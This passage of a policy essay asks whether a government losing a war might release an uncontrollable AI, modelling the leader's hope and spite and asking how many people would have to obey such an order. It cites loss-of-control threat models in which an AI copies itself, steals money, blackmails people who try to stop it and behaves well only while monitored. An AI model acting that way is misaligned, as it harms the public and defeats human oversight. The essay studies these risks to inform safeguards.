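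A losing government would feel most of these pressures more strongly than a winning one. It would have less time and fewer staff, and its best engineers might already have left. As officials died or deserted, fewer people would remain who could object to a reckless order. This might happen in many wars. Kempkey and colleagues cite a count of 61 active conflicts involving a state in 2024, the most in any year since 1946.

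Kempkey and colleagues call loss of control the most speculative of their hypotheses. They do not try to put numbers on it, whereas they set out the risks of great-power war and terrorism as products of separate factors. The pressure to deploy depends on how much speed or power a government gives up by making a system safe. If it gives up very little, a desperate government has no reason to skip the safety work. Armies also prefer predictable weapons, and none of this can happen unless these governments get hold of highly capable AI. The paper is therefore a reason to study losing governments more closely, but it is not yet much evidence about what they would do.

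The AI race is another reason to expect gambles. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which treated losing to an adversary as worse than risking nuclear war. They think similar reasoning could lead officials to tolerate a 10 percent or higher chance of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind a rival. For comparison, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. A 10 percent risk is more than 30,000 times as high.

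Hendrycks and colleagues are writing about competing states, not states with enemy troops in their capital. But if officials would accept such a risk to avoid second place, a leader with much more to lose from defeat might accept a larger one. Most people who used the slogan presumably hoped to end up neither dead nor Red, although its stated preference for death over communist rule could also be read as spite.

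### Threats and heirs

A government might threaten to release an uncontrollable AI if anyone invaded. The threat could be frightening because one state's loss of control endangers every other state, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out. Althaus and colleagues suggest that people tend to believe fanatics' threats more readily than their promises, so a fanatical leader might deter an invasion with a threat that nobody would believe from a moderate leader.

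If the invasion came anyway, carrying out the threat would gain nothing, just as with Taiwan's chip factories. A leader might still do it out of pride or a sense of honor, or the release might be automatic. Blowing up a factory mostly hurts its owners and customers, but a loose AI would endanger countries that had nothing to do with the war, and some of them might help the invader sabotage the system first. A sensible government would therefore be reluctant to make the threat. If a leader did carry it out, it would be hard to tell whether they did so to keep their word or out of anger.

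The leader might instead sincerely prefer an AI to the enemy as ruler of the future. This isn't necessarily spite, because the leader may believe that the victor will use obedient AI to set up a dictatorship that nobody can overthrow. An AI with unknown goals might then look like the better bet, since there is some chance that it would treat people well.

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec looked forward to intelligent machines as humanity's descendants. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis predicted in *The Artilect War* (2005) that some people would want to build godlike machines even at the risk of human extinction, and that others would go to war to stop them. Neither was writing about a defeated leader deciding whether to release an uncontrollable AI.

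Althaus and colleagues suggest that obedient AI in the hands of fanatics could be worse than AI that escapes control, which is closer to the premise such a leader would need. They recommend keeping advanced AI away from fanatics through better security and limits on access to computing power, not releasing uncontrollable AI. But leaders at war usually regard the enemy as fanatical, so a defeated leader could use the premise to justify a release anyway.

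A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum worried that longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be a moral priority, could produce its own fanatics. The reader thought that anyone certain enough could calculate that an almost infinite future benefit justifies any means today. The co-author shared this concern. A leader could hand the world to an AI for the same reason, without hating anybody.

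According to Speer, Hitler believed that the future belongs to whoever is stronger. A leader who shared that belief could easily say that the future belongs to a stronger AI.

### Two leaders compared

We can use the rule to work out how much hope or spite a leader would need to release the AI. Suppose two leaders both value avoiding defeat at V = 1,000 and expect a release to do h = 500 units of harm to the enemy. They differ only in how much they care about their own people. One values the survivors and counts the damage to them as c = 300, while the other has stopped caring about them and counts it as c = 10.

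| What the leader would need in order to release the AI | Values the survivors (c = 300) | Does not (c = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Believed chance of rescue, with no spite | more than 30% | more than 1% |
| Spite (s), with no hope of rescue | more than 0.6 | more than 0.02 |
| Spite (s), with a 0.5% chance of rescue | more than 0.59 | more than 0.01 |

A desperate leader could probably believe that an AI nobody can direct has a 1 percent chance of rescuing them, but a 30 percent chance would be much harder to believe. Similarly, judging by the Slovak experiment, very few people would be spiteful enough to have an s above 0.6. Many more might have an s above 0.02, since that only requires being willing to give up one unit to destroy 50.

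The results also depend on how dangerous the leader thinks the AI is. Suppose the leader who values the survivors sees a 20 percent chance that the AI will do all this damage and an 80 percent chance that it will do none. The expected loss falls from 300 to 60, so a 6 percent chance of rescue is now enough. Underrating the danger does not lower the amount of spite needed, because the expected harm to the enemy falls by the same proportion, from 500 to 100. Without hope of rescue, this leader would still need an s above 0.6 (60 divided by 100).

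Warnings from scientists would therefore work best on a hopeful leader who cares about the survivors, and much less well on one who is indifferent to them. If a warning convinced the indifferent leader that the AI was twice as dangerous, c would rise from 10 to 20, and a 2 percent chance of rescue would still be enough reason to release it. A warning might even encourage a spiteful leader.

A larger V has much the same effect as caring less about the survivors. If the first leader expected to be hanged after a defeat, or regarded the regime as sacred, V might be 10,000 instead of 1,000. The leader would then need only a 3 percent chance of rescue to release the AI, instead of 30 percent, despite caring about the survivors as much as before.

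### How many people would have to obey?

A leader who wants to release an AI usually needs other people to do it. The Japanese plague attack of 1945 would have needed more than 700 people, and General Umezu's refusal was enough to stop it that spring. Speer and many local officials obstructed Hitler's demolitions. Releasing an AI might take far fewer people. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that one person could cause a loss of control by releasing a capable agent without safeguards, and that control might then be impossible to regain. They think such a system could copy itself, steal money to fund its plans, and blackmail people who tried to stop it.

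A leader's order to release an AI is less likely to be carried out when more people have to obey it. If the order must pass through ten officials who each have an 80 percent chance of obeying, all ten will obey only about 11 percent of the time (0.8¹⁰). If it needs only one official, the chance is 80 percent. But the leader might also be able to ask many people who could each release the system alone. If there are 20 such engineers and each has only a 5 percent chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one agrees is about 64 percent (1 − 0.95²⁰). These calculations assume that people decide independently, which frightened officials rarely do. Any one of those engineers could also release the AI without an order from the leader.

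One person would be enough only if that person already had a powerful model without safeguards and the computers to run it. Hendrycks and colleagues mention ChaosGPT, an AI agent instructed to cause harm, and call it impotent. But it dates from 2023 and ran on a model far weaker than those of late 2026, so its failure is not very reassuring.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Chin and colleagues cite, describes loss of control in terms of AI systems operating outside human control. Chin and colleagues argue that systems far below superintelligence could cause enough disruption for people to lose control over things like a reliable food supply. A released AI could therefore ruin a country even if it were not capable of ruling it, so a leader who wanted only destruction might not need the most advanced model.

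AI companies watch for signs that a model could escape human control. Chin and colleagues report that Meta's 2026 safety policy covers several abilities that could help a model escape, including doing AI research without human help, noticing when somebody is testing or monitoring it, and changing its behavior in response. The list does not prove that Meta's current models could escape, because Meta may have included abilities it fears future models will have. But a leader could not easily check whether a model with these abilities would stay loyal, because it might behave well only while engineers were watching.

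Most governments that might lose a war in the next few years do not have an AI of this kind. The leading AI companies are mostly American, and the United States is in no danger of occupation. A weaker government could download a published model, but releasing it would add little danger, because anyone else with enough computers could have done the same. Releasing a powerful model that the government had stolen or built, and that few others had, would be much more dangerous. Kempkey and colleagues expect that rising capabilities, arms races and openly published models could spread such systems to more governments and armed groups, but they do not predict when.

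A reader of the fanaticism essay argued that limiting decision-makers' power would be more robust than judging whose beliefs are fanatical. For AI, this could mean requiring several people to approve any access to a powerful model that lacks safeguards, so that no single frightened or vengeful engineer could release it. A desperate leader might try to abolish the rule, but would first have to overcome the people who enforced it.
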